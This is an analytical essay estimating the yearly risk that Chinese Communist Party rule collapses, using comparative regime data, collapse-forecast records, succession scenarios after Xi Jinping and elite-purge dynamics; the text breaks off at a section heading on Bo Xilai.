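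Most of these governments began weak. They then made powerful enemies by seizing property, attacking religion or exporting their revolution, and seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. A few regimes fell in those wars. The survivors emerged with what Levitsky and Way call three pillars: a ruling elite that stays united in a crisis, an army and police that the party built and can trust, and a society without rival organisations. These pillars guard respectively against elite defection, coups and mass protest, three of the main ways autocracies fall.

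In China, much of the fighting came before the party took power in 1949. Civil war and land reform wiped out the local gentry, warlords, secret societies and clan networks that had limited earlier governments. The party and the army had developed together, and the army stayed loyal during the Cultural Revolution even while Mao encouraged factions to fight each other. In 1989, veterans of the Long March, the retreat that saved the Communist armies from destruction in the 1930s, helped unite the leadership behind a crackdown.

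The theory's statistics come from *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020), which analysed every authoritarian regime between 1900 and 2015. Of the revolutionary regimes, 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of the rest. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) reports that revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, and others 15. Other party-based regimes are a fairer comparison for China, and Levitsky and Way still put the yearly risk of collapse for revolutionary regimes at less than half the risk for those regimes.

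This result depends heavily on a few countries. In an appendix, Lachapelle and colleagues drop the longest-lived revolutionary regimes one after another. When they control for the type of regime and leave out Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam, they can no longer reliably distinguish the effect of revolution from zero. Without those controls, the effect shrinks but remains even after they also drop Cuba and Algeria. The test is harsh because it removes the cases the theory is meant to explain. Still, the evidence for China's special durability comes largely from China and three or four countries like it.

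Elite cohesion is also hard to measure. Levitsky and Way count an elite as cohesive if senior officials rarely defect to the opposition, even in a crisis. That is close to saying that a regime survives because nobody has brought it down. They also treat purges as compatible with cohesion, arguing that Stalin and Mao could purge so many colleagues without a split only because the elite was so united. They may be right, but an observer in Beijing would then see very little before a split that could count as evidence against the theory.

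Levitsky and Way expect the pillars to weaken with age, at different speeds. Elite cohesion goes first, as the founders die, threats recede, and ambition and patronage replace ideology. The willingness to shoot at crowds probably fades as well. In the Soviet Union, the use of large-scale violence against protesters fell sharply in the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died, and in the late 1980s its leaders struggled to get the armed services to crack down. Surveillance, party control of the army and the weakness of organised opposition last much longer. If this is right, China in 2026 still has the pillars that prevent protest from becoming organised, but has lost much of the elite cohesion it had in 1989.

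### The case that the party is decaying

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, has long argued that the party is decaying from within. In *China's Trapped Transition* (2006), he argued that gradual reform would stall halfway because officials who profit from a half-reformed economy have an incentive to block further change. In his account, these officials use public power for private gain, and the centre gradually loses control of them. In *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), he examined 260 corruption cases in which officials had colluded with businesspeople and with each other. This kind of decay can happen without an opposition movement, so the weakness of Chinese civil society does not protect the party from it.

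Pei was right about the extent of corruption, as Xi's own campaign against it has confirmed. He was less accurate about the consequences. China's economy more than doubled in the ten years after his 2006 book, and the central leadership was able to discipline a very large number of officials. He might answer that the campaign hasn't solved the problem if it has had to go on for fourteen years.

David Shambaugh's forecast drew more attention, partly because he had been a cautious scholar with good contacts in the party. Shambaugh (2015), in *The Coming Chinese Crackup*, declared in the *Wall Street Journal* that the endgame of communist rule had begun. He offered five signs:

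- Rich Chinese were preparing to leave. In one survey of 393 millionaires and billionaires, 64% had emigrated or planned to.
- Repression had grown harsher since 2009, which he took as a symptom of insecurity.
- Officials were only pretending to believe. At a party school bookshop, he found that the staff were giving away a pamphlet by Xi because nobody bought it.
- Corruption was too deeply rooted in one-party rule for any campaign to remove.
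- Economic reforms had stalled because state companies and local officials blocked them.

He gave no date, but expected the end to be long, messy and violent, and wouldn't rule out a coup against Xi.

The essay looks better as a description of Xi than as a forecast. Shambaugh correctly rejected the view, held by some experts at the time, that Xi's harshness might be a prelude to reform. He also saw early that the regime was undoing the careful political reforms of the previous decade, which included many of the institutions Nathan had praised. But he thought Xi was "overplaying a weak hand" and had no loyal followers to promote, and seven years later Xi filled the leadership with loyalists. He also wrote that China would never become an innovative society without relaxing its political controls. China hasn't relaxed them and is now one of the two leading powers in AI.

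Shambaugh's method also had a weakness, because emigration, insincere officials and corruption are common in regimes that last for decades, though they may be common in regimes about to collapse as well. To know how much these signs should worry the party, he would have needed to check how often they appear in autocracies that survive.

A more systematic argument for decay concerns personalist rule, in which one man holds power rather than the party's institutions. In the data published with *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), personalist regimes last far less time than party regimes. Their leaders have a strong reason to hold on to power, since 69% of ousted personalist leaders face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of those ousted in party regimes. If Xi is turning China's party regime into a personalist one, the country may be moving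 into a shorter-lived category of regime.

Geddes and colleagues place Egypt under Hosni Mubarak and Tunisia under Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali among the party regimes closest to the border between these categories, because each had an entrenched ruling party but a president who made many of the decisions himself. Both regimes fell in 2011. However, neither had come out of a social revolution as Levitsky and Way define it, and neither party had much popular loyalty.

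The statistical evidence is weaker than the comparison of averages suggests. Lachapelle and colleagues estimated how several features of a regime change its yearly risk of breakdown. A party element cuts the risk by more than 60%, pure military rule roughly doubles it, and a personalist element makes no detectable difference. But their model assumes that a personalist element has the same effect in every kind of regime, so it may miss an effect specific to regimes with a ruling party. The safest reading is that personalist regimes without strong parties are short-lived, and that there is little evidence on what happens when one man controls a strong party. Geddes and colleagues' later finding about what happens when such men die in office is a better reason to worry about China than the averages are.

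### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes, Wright and Frantz classified the regimes of countries with more than a million people for every year from 1946 to 2010. They define a regime as a set of rules for choosing leaders and policies. An autocratic regime begins when someone takes power other than through a reasonably fair election, an elected government stops its rivals from competing, or the army bars popular parties or dictates policy. It ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, a different group seizes power by force, or the rulers themselves change the rules about who can lead.

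These definitions produce 280 regimes. Iran counts as two, the Shah's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979, although the country was never democratic in between. China counts as one from 1949, since every leader has come from the same party. If Chinese generals took over the choice of leaders, the regime would count as having ended, even if they kept the party's name and flag.

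The coders also sorted regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. This could be a ruling party, the military as an institution, a royal family or one man. The main results from Geddes and colleagues are:

| Type of regime | How long it lasts | How it usually ends | How often democracy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | Roughly 23 years at the median | By force in over 60% of cases | About two times in three since 1990, less than half the time over the whole period |
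| Personalist | 8 years at the median, taken together with military regimes | By force in over 80% of cases | About half the time since 1990 |
| Military | About 13% fail each year | More often by election or negotiation than by force | More often than not |
| Monarchy | About 2% fail each year | Mostly by force | In one country out of eight |

The median duration of all 280 regimes is 14 years. Leaders last about half as long, and roughly half the time the regime survives the leader's fall. At most about a quarter of leadership changes lead to democracy.

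What replaces a regime depends heavily on how it falls. Fewer than one in five breakdowns by force led to democracy, compared with nearly three in four of those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that this is a simple comparison, and that whatever makes a collapse violent may also make democracy less likely afterwards. Even so, scenarios in which a coup or uprising topples the Chinese party and free elections follow, such as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, describe a sequence that has been uncommon.

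Communist regimes have also tended to fall at the same time. Of the sixteen communist countries of 1988, only five kept their old regimes through the crisis that followed. A yearly failure rate calculated in 1988 from their whole history would have been modest, and would have badly understated the risk over the next three years. The averages treat each regime as a separate case, but a shock that hits many at once can make a few years far more dangerous than the rest. Advanced AI could conceivably be such a shock, or could protect regimes from the next one. The data can't show whether it would do either, because they end in 2010.

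### Turning a yearly risk into a probability

The chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during that year is its hazard rate, written *h*. To last *T* years, the regime has to survive every one of them. If the rate stays constant, the chance of doing so is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and the chance of breakdown is what remains:

**P(breakdown within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T***

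| Yearly rate | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |

The same formula can convert a survival figure into an annual risk of falling. The median of 14 years for all autocracies implies a risk of about 5% a year, since a regime facing that risk has an even chance of lasting 14 years. The median of about 23 years for party regimes implies about 3%. For the revolutionary regimes, 71% of which survived for thirty years, the implied risk is about 1.1%.

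Levitsky and Way's list of twenty regimes gives a more direct estimate. Eleven had ended by 2022, and the twenty had ruled for about 767 years in total, so they fell at a rate of 1.4% a year. But the list includes several new governments destroyed by foreign armies, which are a poor comparison for China, where the party has ruled for decades. Eleven of the twenty regimes lasted more than forty years. They ruled for a total of about 212 years beyond that point, during which four of them (Albania, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and Mexico) fell, a rate of 1.9% a year. With only four cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

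Old age doesn't seem to have made these regimes much safer. Only those in Mexico, the Soviet Union and China had lasted more than seventy years by 2022, and the first two are gone, but three cases are too few to show that age makes a regime more fragile.

The chance that Communist Party rule in China falls can defensibly be put at 1 to 3% a year, with 2% as a reasonable single figure. The low end fully counts the stabilizing effect of the party's revolutionary origins and its control over society. The high end treats China as an ordinary party regime, which the erosion of its succession rules might justify. A rate well below 1% would mean that China is more stable than revolutionary regimes have been as a group. That's possible, because no other regime has had its wealth or means of surveillance, but the historical data can't support it. Only evidence of an actual crisis, such as a contested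 succession or divided security forces, would justify a rate well above 3%.

This range implies a 2 to 6% chance that the party loses power in the two years to the end of 2028, when Anthropic's two stories end. The chance rises to 13 to 35% over the fourteen years to 2040, the period of the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence.

In reality the risk will vary from year to year, so the chance of surviving a period is the product of the chances of surviving each year. If, for illustration, China faced a 1% risk in nine ordinary years and a 10% risk in the year of a leadership handover, the ten-year chance of breakdown would be 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.9, or about 18%. That is the same as for a steady 2% a year, so the variation hardly matters in a ten-year scenario. In a two-year scenario, the date of the handover matters a good deal, because the risk is 2% without the handover year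 and 11% with it.

### The record of collapse forecasts

In 2001 the lawyer and writer Gordon Chang published *The Coming Collapse of China*. As Levine (2015) recounts in *Is China Cracking Up*, Chang argued that party rule would inevitably end because festering economic problems would turn into social ones. He expected this to happen within about ten years, but in late 2011 he moved the date to 2012.

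Shambaugh's later book avoided this problem by making the forecast conditional and leaving out the date. Wasserstrom, in *The Great Fall of China*, summarizes its claim as a warning that without major political reform the economy will tank and the party will crumble, at no exact time. Ten years later the reforms haven't come and the party hasn't crumbled, but no one can say the forecast has failed, because it set no deadline.

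Most China specialists were sceptical of Shambaugh's original essay, according to the Lowy Institute, but The Diplomat's *The End of CCP Rule and the Collapse of China* (2015) agreed that the endgame had begun. It argued that communist regimes seem to reach their limit at around seventy years, citing as its main precedent the Soviet Union, which lasted seventy-four. China passed that age in 2023. The Chinese dissident writer Mo Zhixu went further than Shambaugh. In *China's Future*, Mo (2016) acknowledged that many people had predicted collapse since 1989, but he still called authoritarian resilience an illusion.

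This record of failure is only weak evidence that the risk is low. With a constant 1% annual risk of losing power, the party would have had about a 69% chance of surviving from June 1989 until today. At 3% it would have had about a 32% chance. Because its survival is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, we should lean towards the lower end of the range without abandoning the upper end. Its survival does rule out the risk that the boldest forecasters had in mind, since at 10% a year the party would have had only a 2% chance of lasting this long.

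Experts have also failed to foresee collapses. Few in the West predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, as Shambaugh points out, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised almost everyone. A lack of alarm among specialists is therefore weak evidence that a regime is safe. Chang's 2001 prediction that the Chinese party would fall within ten years had perhaps a 10 to 26% chance of coming true. That made it unlikely but not unreasonable, and his main mistake was calling the collapse inevitable.

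## Leader succession after Xi Jinping

The Chinese Communist Party could outlast Xi Jinping by generations. Xi turned 73 in June 2026, has named no heir, and has weakened most of the rules that would help his colleagues choose a successor. An average man of his age has about a one in five chance of dying before the end of 2032. Most dictatorships have survived their leader's death, so the party would probably keep power if he died, but his successor's aims are hard to predict.

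### How succession turns into a crisis

Naming an heir creates problems for a leader even while he is healthy. Officials then have a reason to court the heir as well as the leader, because the heir will one day control their careers. Anyone who wants the leader gone early also knows whom to rally behind. Neil Thomas, a China analyst, adds in Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* that allies passed over for the role may work against the heir or even the leader.

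*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how a planned succession went wrong in Kazakhstan. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept control behind the scenes as chairman of the Security Council. When protests began in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful people linked to him. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

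A leader therefore has good reason to delay naming a successor, but the delay gives his subordinates reason to prepare for a fight. They know that the top job will fall vacant without an agreed claimant, and that the winner may jail the losers. Even an official who would rather do nothing has to seek allies in the police, the leaders' bodyguard and the personnel department, in case his rivals do so first. In 2024, Thomas saw two possible camps among Xi's followers, one with ties to Fujian province and the other to Zhejiang. He thought the Fujian camp had better connections to the security forces, partly through two generals on the Central Military Commission. Both generals have since fallen from power, so his account is out of date.

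When succession rules are clear, an ambitious official who expects a vacancy in a known year will usually wait for it. Research by Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein suggests that succession rules protect dictators from coups for this reason. Where the rules are weak, contenders have no agreed way to establish who has won, and control of armed men matters more.

### Mao, Hua and Deng

Mao Zedong had several intended successors. He turned on Liu Shaoqi, who died in captivity in 1969. His next choice, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. Mao then considered Wang Hongwen, changed his mind, and settled on a little-known official, Hua Guofeng, five months before his own death in September 1976.

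Within a month, Hua and his allies had arrested the "Gang of Four", a group of radical leaders that included Wang and Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. The arrests depended on the support of the unit that guarded the top leaders. Hua now headed the party, the government and the army, but he was China's most powerful man for barely two years. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged earlier in 1976, returned to office in 1977 and had outmanoeuvred Hua by the end of 1978.

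Thomas recommends Joseph Torigian's history of the period, which finds that personal prestige, control of the security forces, and skill at manipulating the selection process decide such struggles. Hua had little standing beyond Mao's choice of him, while Deng had known the party's veterans and generals for decades. In the two years after Mao's death, Hua held all the top titles but was losing power to Deng, who never held the highest of them. A scenario writer who replaces Xi should therefore be careful about assuming that the new General Secretary is in charge.

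### A ten-year norm that worked once

Deng wanted to prevent another lifelong dictatorship. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms. This was a weak barrier, because the presidency is the least important of the three top posts, Deng never held it, and the party set no such limit for its General Secretary.

From 1993, Jiang Zemin was General Secretary, military chairman and president at once. He could be president for only ten years, so officials came to expect him to give up the other posts too. Age limits were also improvised. Jiang used a retirement age of 70 to push out a rival in 1997, when he was 71 himself, and lowered it to 68 in 2002 to end another rival's career.

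In *After Xi*, McGregor and Blanchette count only one complete and orderly handover under this system, when Xi succeeded Hu Jintao in 2012. The 2002 handover was incomplete because Jiang Zemin kept control of the military. Many observers nevertheless took the 2012 handover as proof that succession had become institutionalized. One success in thirty years was weak evidence, especially since it depended on Hu's willingness to step down.

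By late 2017, Xi had no obvious successor left. The authorities had detained one candidate, Sun Zhengcai, in August, and another, Hu Chunhua, failed to reach the Politburo Standing Committee in October. In March 2018, the legislature abolished the presidential term limit. State media argued that one person should serve as president, party leader and military chief, and that the rules for the three posts should therefore match. Adding term limits to the other two posts would also have made the rules match. Cai Xia, a former professor at the party's main training school, later complained that nobody on the Central Committee had dared to object to abolishing the limit.

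### Four scenarios from 2021

In 2021, McGregor, a former *Financial Times* bureau chief in Beijing, and Blanchette, who now heads RAND's China research centre, described four ways Xi's rule might end. They declined to rank them by likelihood.

In the first scenario, Xi would hand over at least two of his three posts at the 2022 congress. He kept all three, so it did not happen.

In the second scenario, Xi would retire in 2027 or 2032, perhaps keeping the army post or the presidency for a while to protect himself. McGregor and Blanchette cite research showing that 41% of autocrats suffer exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders. They reasoned that an heir for 2027 would almost certainly have to join the Standing Committee in 2022 and be under 63 at the time. Only Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, who was born in 1962, met both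 conditions. But Ding has no seat on the Central Military Commission, and Xi has shown no sign of preparing to retire. A handover in 2027 now looks very unlikely, but one in 2032 is still possible if Xi starts grooming someone at the coming congress.

The third scenario is a challenge or coup, which McGregor and Blanchette thought extremely unlikely without a wider crisis. Plotters would have to communicate while being watched by security services that Xi controls. An official who criticised Xi at a Politburo meeting could not know beforehand whether anyone would join in, and would probably end his political career if nobody did. Four years later, *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) still found no visible sign that Xi's authority had meaningfully eroded.

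Czin argued that the fall of someone from Xi's innermost circle would be a better sign of weakness than the fall of officials Xi has promoted since 2012, whom he can discard without much danger. Czin placed General Zhang Youxia in that circle, and Zhang has since lost his position. But Czin hasn't concluded that Xi is about to fall. He and Allie Matthias, also at the Brookings Institution, now stress that Xi has turned the anti-corruption campaign on his own allies, which makes it harder for him to rebuild a team he trusts.

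Xi could also die suddenly or become incapacitated, which becomes more likely every year. Under the party's rules, the Central Committee would then meet and elect a new General Secretary from the Standing Committee. Thomas points out a gap in this procedure, because the Politburo calls the Central Committee's meetings but the General Secretary calls the Politburo's. He suggests that the head of the party's Secretariat, who was Cai Qi when Thomas wrote, might claim the right to call the first meeting. At least 103 of the Central Committee's 205 members must attend, and a majority of those present can decide, so in theory 52 people could choose China's next ruler.

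Missing members could also prevent a decision. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that only 162 full members attended the October meeting. If the quorum is still 103, a faction could block a vote by keeping 60 of them away. In practice, the main contenders would probably agree on a name in private before a formal vote. A fight over the quorum would be a sign that those talks had failed.

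Incapacity could be harder to handle than death. If the presidency falls vacant, the vice-president takes over, but no published rule specifies who decides that a General Secretary is too ill to serve. Stalin lay dying for almost five days in 1953 while his colleagues plotted against one another, and Leonid Brezhnev declined for years. Czin thinks Xi could plausibly suffer meaningful cognitive decline during a fourth term. If he did, orders would still go out in his name, and outsiders might not know for months who was writing them.

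### An heir and a fourth term as of December 2026

Xi has not publicly said that he will stay on in 2027, but almost all the evidence suggests he will. The October communique still describes the leadership as having Xi "at its core". The Spanish news agency EFE, in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), reported that Czin and Matthias saw the October plenum as preparation for a fourth term. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China specialist, also expected Xi to continue but warned that the lack of an heir doesn't guarantee it.

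Ríos named Ding as someone to watch but found no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. If Xi enforces the usual retirement age, Ding is the only member of the Standing Committee young enough to stay in 2027. He also oversees artificial intelligence and advanced technology, according to Al Majalla's *Xi Jinping and China's deferred succession question* (2026). But Ding would be 70 by the end of 2032, which is rather old to begin a long period in power.

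To identify a successor, Czin suggests looking for a civilian born in the 1960s or later who sits on the Standing Committee and is also a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Xi held both posts before he took over, and he has been the commission's only civilian member since 2012. The October plenum promoted General Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but put no civilian on the commission. Even a clear heir chosen in 2027 might not last. By Czin's count, every heir apparent in the history of the People's Republic except Hu Jintao and Xi ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised.

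On 24 November, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced a disciplinary case against Chen, a Politburo member born in 1964. In July, Al Majalla had listed him as a possible recruit to the Standing Committee. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, interprets his fall as an example of a dictator's inability to tolerate potential successors. This is possible, but the only reason given in the official notice is "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". Chen is also the fourth Politburo member to come under investigation since 2025 (The Straits Times, *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation*, 2026). When about one in six Politburo members falls in two years, some of those whom observers consider future leaders will fall too, whatever the reason.

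### What has happened when dictators died in office

In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They count a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same basic rules. They summarised the figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*.

| | After a death in office | After other leader exits |
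|---|---|---|
| Regime in place the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because the other exits include coups and revolts, many of which removed the leader and the regime together. Ordinary years are a better comparison. Autocracies have faced about a 5% risk of breakdown a year, or about 23% over five years. After a leader's death, 24% fell within five years, but 13% fell in the first year alone, more than twice the usual rate. A leader's death therefore seems to raise the risk briefly. The true increase may be somewhat larger, because leaders who die in office have usually ruled for a long time (16 years on average), and their regimes were probably safer than most.

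Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the high survival rate to the interests of the remaining elite, who chose to support the dead leader, owe their positions to the system, and could lose them in a public fight. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave the presidency to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite gave it to the prime minister, and the country stayed calm. A succession can break the written rules without becoming a crisis if the elite agrees on it.

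Highly personalised dictatorships, without a strong party or military, collapsed in 22% of cases, compared with 6% for dictatorships with stronger institutions. Recent protests or coups also raised the risk. In an interview for Meduza's *a very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher working on the same questions said about 80% of personalist regimes survive.

China has one of the strongest ruling parties in the world, so it belongs closer to the 6% group, though Xi's concentration of power has moved it some way towards the other group. Only about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, so one or two different outcomes would have noticeably changed the comparison between these percentages. Five years may also be too short to capture the full effect. Yugoslavia's communist regime would count as a survivor in these figures, although it fell about ten years after Josip Broz Tito died in 1980.

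The two researchers' 2022 study covers 181 leaders of autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Among personalist leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, 40% died in office, as did 50% of those aged 65 or over. Protests removed 20% of all leaders in this long-ruling group, and coups were rare. Xi won't join the group until November 2032, when he would reach twenty years in power. If he rules that long, he will be more likely to die in office than to leave it in any other single way.

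### The arithmetic of age

According to American life tables, an average man of 73 has a roughly 3% chance of dying within a year, and this risk rises by about a tenth with each further year of age. His chance of surviving the two years to the end of 2028 is therefore 0.97 × 0.967, or about 94%.

Xi's risk may be lower or higher than the average man's, so the table also shows the results for half and one and a half times the average risk.

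| Xi's yearly risk | Alive at the end of 2028 (aged 75) | Alive at the end of 2032 (aged 79) | Alive at the end of 2040 (aged 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 97% | 89% | 65% |
| Average | 94% | 79% | 42% |
| One and a half times the average | 91% | 70% | 26% |

Xi may live longer than the average man of 73, because he has the best medical care in the country and is evidently well enough to work, while the average includes many men who are already seriously ill. Deng lived to 92 and Jiang to 96. But McGregor and Blanchette note that Xi has been a smoker, is overweight and has a very stressful job. His former premier, Li Keqiang, died at 68. The party keeps its leaders' health secret, so outsiders can't tell which of these factors matter more.

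A scenario that ends in 2028 can safely simplify by assuming that Xi stays alive, but that assumption is probably wrong for one that runs to 2040, such as the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence. At the average mortality risk for his age, Xi has a 58% chance of dying before 2040, and illness or retirement could remove him from power sooner.

Multiplying these figures by the collapse rates of 6 and 22% gives a 1 to 5% chance that Xi dies and the regime falls as a result by the end of 2032, and a 3 to 13% chance by the end of 2040. The overall risk of 1 to 3% a year already includes this chance, so the two shouldn't be added.

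### Would China's policies change?

Thomas expects the chance of a change in policy to depend on how well China is doing when Xi goes. Mao left behind a country that had suffered famine and the Cultural Revolution, and both Hua and Deng moved away from his policies. A successor who inherits a China that seems to be succeeding will find fewer allies for such a change. On this reasoning, policies on AI and advanced manufacturing are among the most likely to survive Xi, because Chinese officials can point to results. Economic policy is more likely to change. Thomas can imagine the elite agreeing on more support for private companies and more openness to foreign ones, but he thinks rivalry with the United States would constrain any new leader.

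Wu, in *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*, also treats continuity as the most likely course. He ranks a turn towards pragmatic, pro-market government last of three possibilities because it would require Xi to lose power, so we can infer little from this ranking about what would happen if he did. Czin's forecast of steady policy in a fourth term also depends on Xi remaining in charge, so neither view is strong evidence that a successor would carry on as before.

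Xi will presumably try to choose a successor who would preserve party rule. According to The New York Times' *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?*, he has said that the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake in picking Mikhail Gorbachev. But Gorbachev had risen by satisfying his superiors, and many people expected Xi himself to be relatively liberal. Officials who want promotion under a strong ruler have good reason to hide their disagreements, so decades of loyalty are weak evidence of what they will do once nobody outranks them.

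The speed of change has also varied. The decisive turn after Mao's death took 27 months. Stalin died in March 1953, and by July his successors had agreed to an armistice in Korea, where talks had lasted two years. Changes can also go in opposite directions at once. Deng invaded Vietnam in early 1979, just as he was opening the economy, and Thomas thinks a new leader might similarly want a show of force to prove his control of the army. He considers an invasion of Taiwan unlikely then, but large exercises around the island or clashes on the Indian border are easier to imagine.

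Scenarios can reasonably assume continuity for the first year or two after Xi, with some risk of a sudden reversal on an issue he had personally kept deadlocked. Over five or ten years, they should give much more weight to the precedent of what followed Mao's death in 1976, and include at least one version in which China's new leaders have different goals from Xi's.

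## Purges and splits at the top

An elite split can develop even while the leader is in good health, if the people around him come to think they would be safer without him. Research on other dictators suggests that Xi Jinping's colleagues would find him very hard to remove after fourteen years in power. But he has purged senior officials on a scale unseen since Mao, which gives the survivors more reason to fear him. An open split before the 2027 congress looks unlikely. The purges may do more damage later, when Xi is no longer there to settle disputes.

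### Why dictators usually fall to their own side

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the Yale political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A coup by government, army or security insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
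| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

These figures exclude leaders who died of natural causes, retired or handed over power under the rules, so they don't mean that Xi has a two in three chance of facing a coup. Many of the 205 also ruled countries where the army had seized power before. The figures do show that a dictator faces more danger from his colleagues than from popular protest.

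Svolik explains this with a model of power-sharing. A dictator needs allies to govern and promises them a share of power. He is always tempted to take some of it back, for instance by giving an ally's job to one of his clients. The allies' only real defence is the threat to overthrow him, but they can't see everything he does, and a coup is dangerous, so they let small grabs pass. Each successful grab makes him stronger and a coup less likely to work. After enough grabs, the allies can no longer credibly threaten him, and what Svolik calls a contested autocracy has become an established one.

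In an invented example, an official would gain 1 from a successful coup and lose 4 from a failed one, since failure means prison or death. He should join only if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies *p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4, which means *p* must be above 80%. If the plot needs five people and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all five hold firm is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so he does not join even if all five detest the leader.

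Svolik argues that formal rules can help a leader's allies because everyone notices at the same time when the leader breaks one. By that standard, the decisive year for China was probably 2018, when nobody with power resisted the end of the presidential term limit.

In Svolik's data, the risk of a coup falls the longer a leader has ruled, partly because weak leaders fall early and drop out of the count. One exception is Nikita Khrushchev, who had led the Soviet Communist Party for eleven years when his colleagues removed him in October 1964. Several of the plotters, including the head of the KGB, owed him their careers. The party remained in power for another 27 years after removing him.

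### Weak subordinates, and who commands the guards

A leader who fears a coup might surround himself with people too weak to organise one. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, argues in *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) that Mao did this after the famine of 1959 to 1961 damaged his standing. Mao promoted veterans with a stain on their record, such as officers who had served under his 1930s rival Zhang Guotao, and young radicals with few friends in the army or the bureaucracy.

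The strategy worked for Mao, but the radicals fell within a month of his death. Shih argues that Deng and the other veterans also preferred successors without strong networks of their own, so by 2012 few people at the top could stop a determined General Secretary. If Shih is right, Xi's rise owed much to the weakness of his colleagues, and he has since filled the Politburo with even weaker people.

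Joseph Torigian, a historian at American University, finds that prestige and control of armed men decided Soviet power struggles and Deng's struggle against Hua Guofeng. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), he rejects the usual view that the winner is whoever offers better policies or more jobs to the people who vote. In June 1957 a majority of the Soviet Presidium, the equivalent of the Politburo, turned against Khrushchev, who insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, helped fly the committee's members to Moscow on military aircraft, and they expelled the plotters instead. Khrushchev sacked Zhukov four months later.

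Knowing which Politburo members came up through which province is little help in predicting which faction would win a fight, because it doesn't show who controls the leaders' bodyguard, the Beijing garrison and the files of the discipline inspectorate. *Terminal Authority*, a July 2025 assessment by Ajirotutu and colleagues for the Jamestown Foundation, examines such posts and reports that the Beijing garrison had been without a commander since March, its longest such gap since the early 1960s. Xi may have trusted nobody with the job, or others may have been blocking his choice.

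### The split of 1989

The clearest modern case of division at the top of the party came in the spring of 1989. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformist former General Secretary. On 26 April a *People's Daily* editorial, following Deng's view, condemned the movement as "turmoil". Zhao Ziyang, the General Secretary, was then in North Korea. After returning, he told foreign bankers on 4 May that the students' reasonable demands should be met through legal means. Premier Li Peng wanted to stand by the editorial.

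For about two weeks, China's leaders publicly took two different lines. Officials did not know which to enforce, newspapers reported the demonstrations with unusual freedom, and the crowds grew. On 17 May the leaders met at Deng's house. Accounts differ on the positions they took, but Zhao opposed martial law and Deng, whose only top post was chairman of the Central Military Commission, decided for it. Zhao later insisted in a secretly recorded memoir that the Standing Committee never formally voted.

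The split then spread to the army. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the capital, and seven retired senior officers signed a letter against using the army there. But other commanders obeyed, and no unit fought another. Soldiers cleared the square on the night of 3 June, killing hundreds of people at least. A plenum dismissed Zhao later that month, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

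The case shows how a split among a few leaders can turn a protest into a crisis for the regime. The split delays the response, and the delay shows the public that the leadership is unsure. This split went no further because Deng and the other party elders stood above the quarrel and could end it. No comparable group exists now. Ajirotutu and colleagues note that the Central Advisory Commission, which gave elders a formal role under Deng, has no successor, and that the retired leaders rumoured to be plotting are all over 80. Xi can settle an argument among his subordinates, but nobody could settle an argument about Xi as Deng did.

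### Bo Xilai, a contained case

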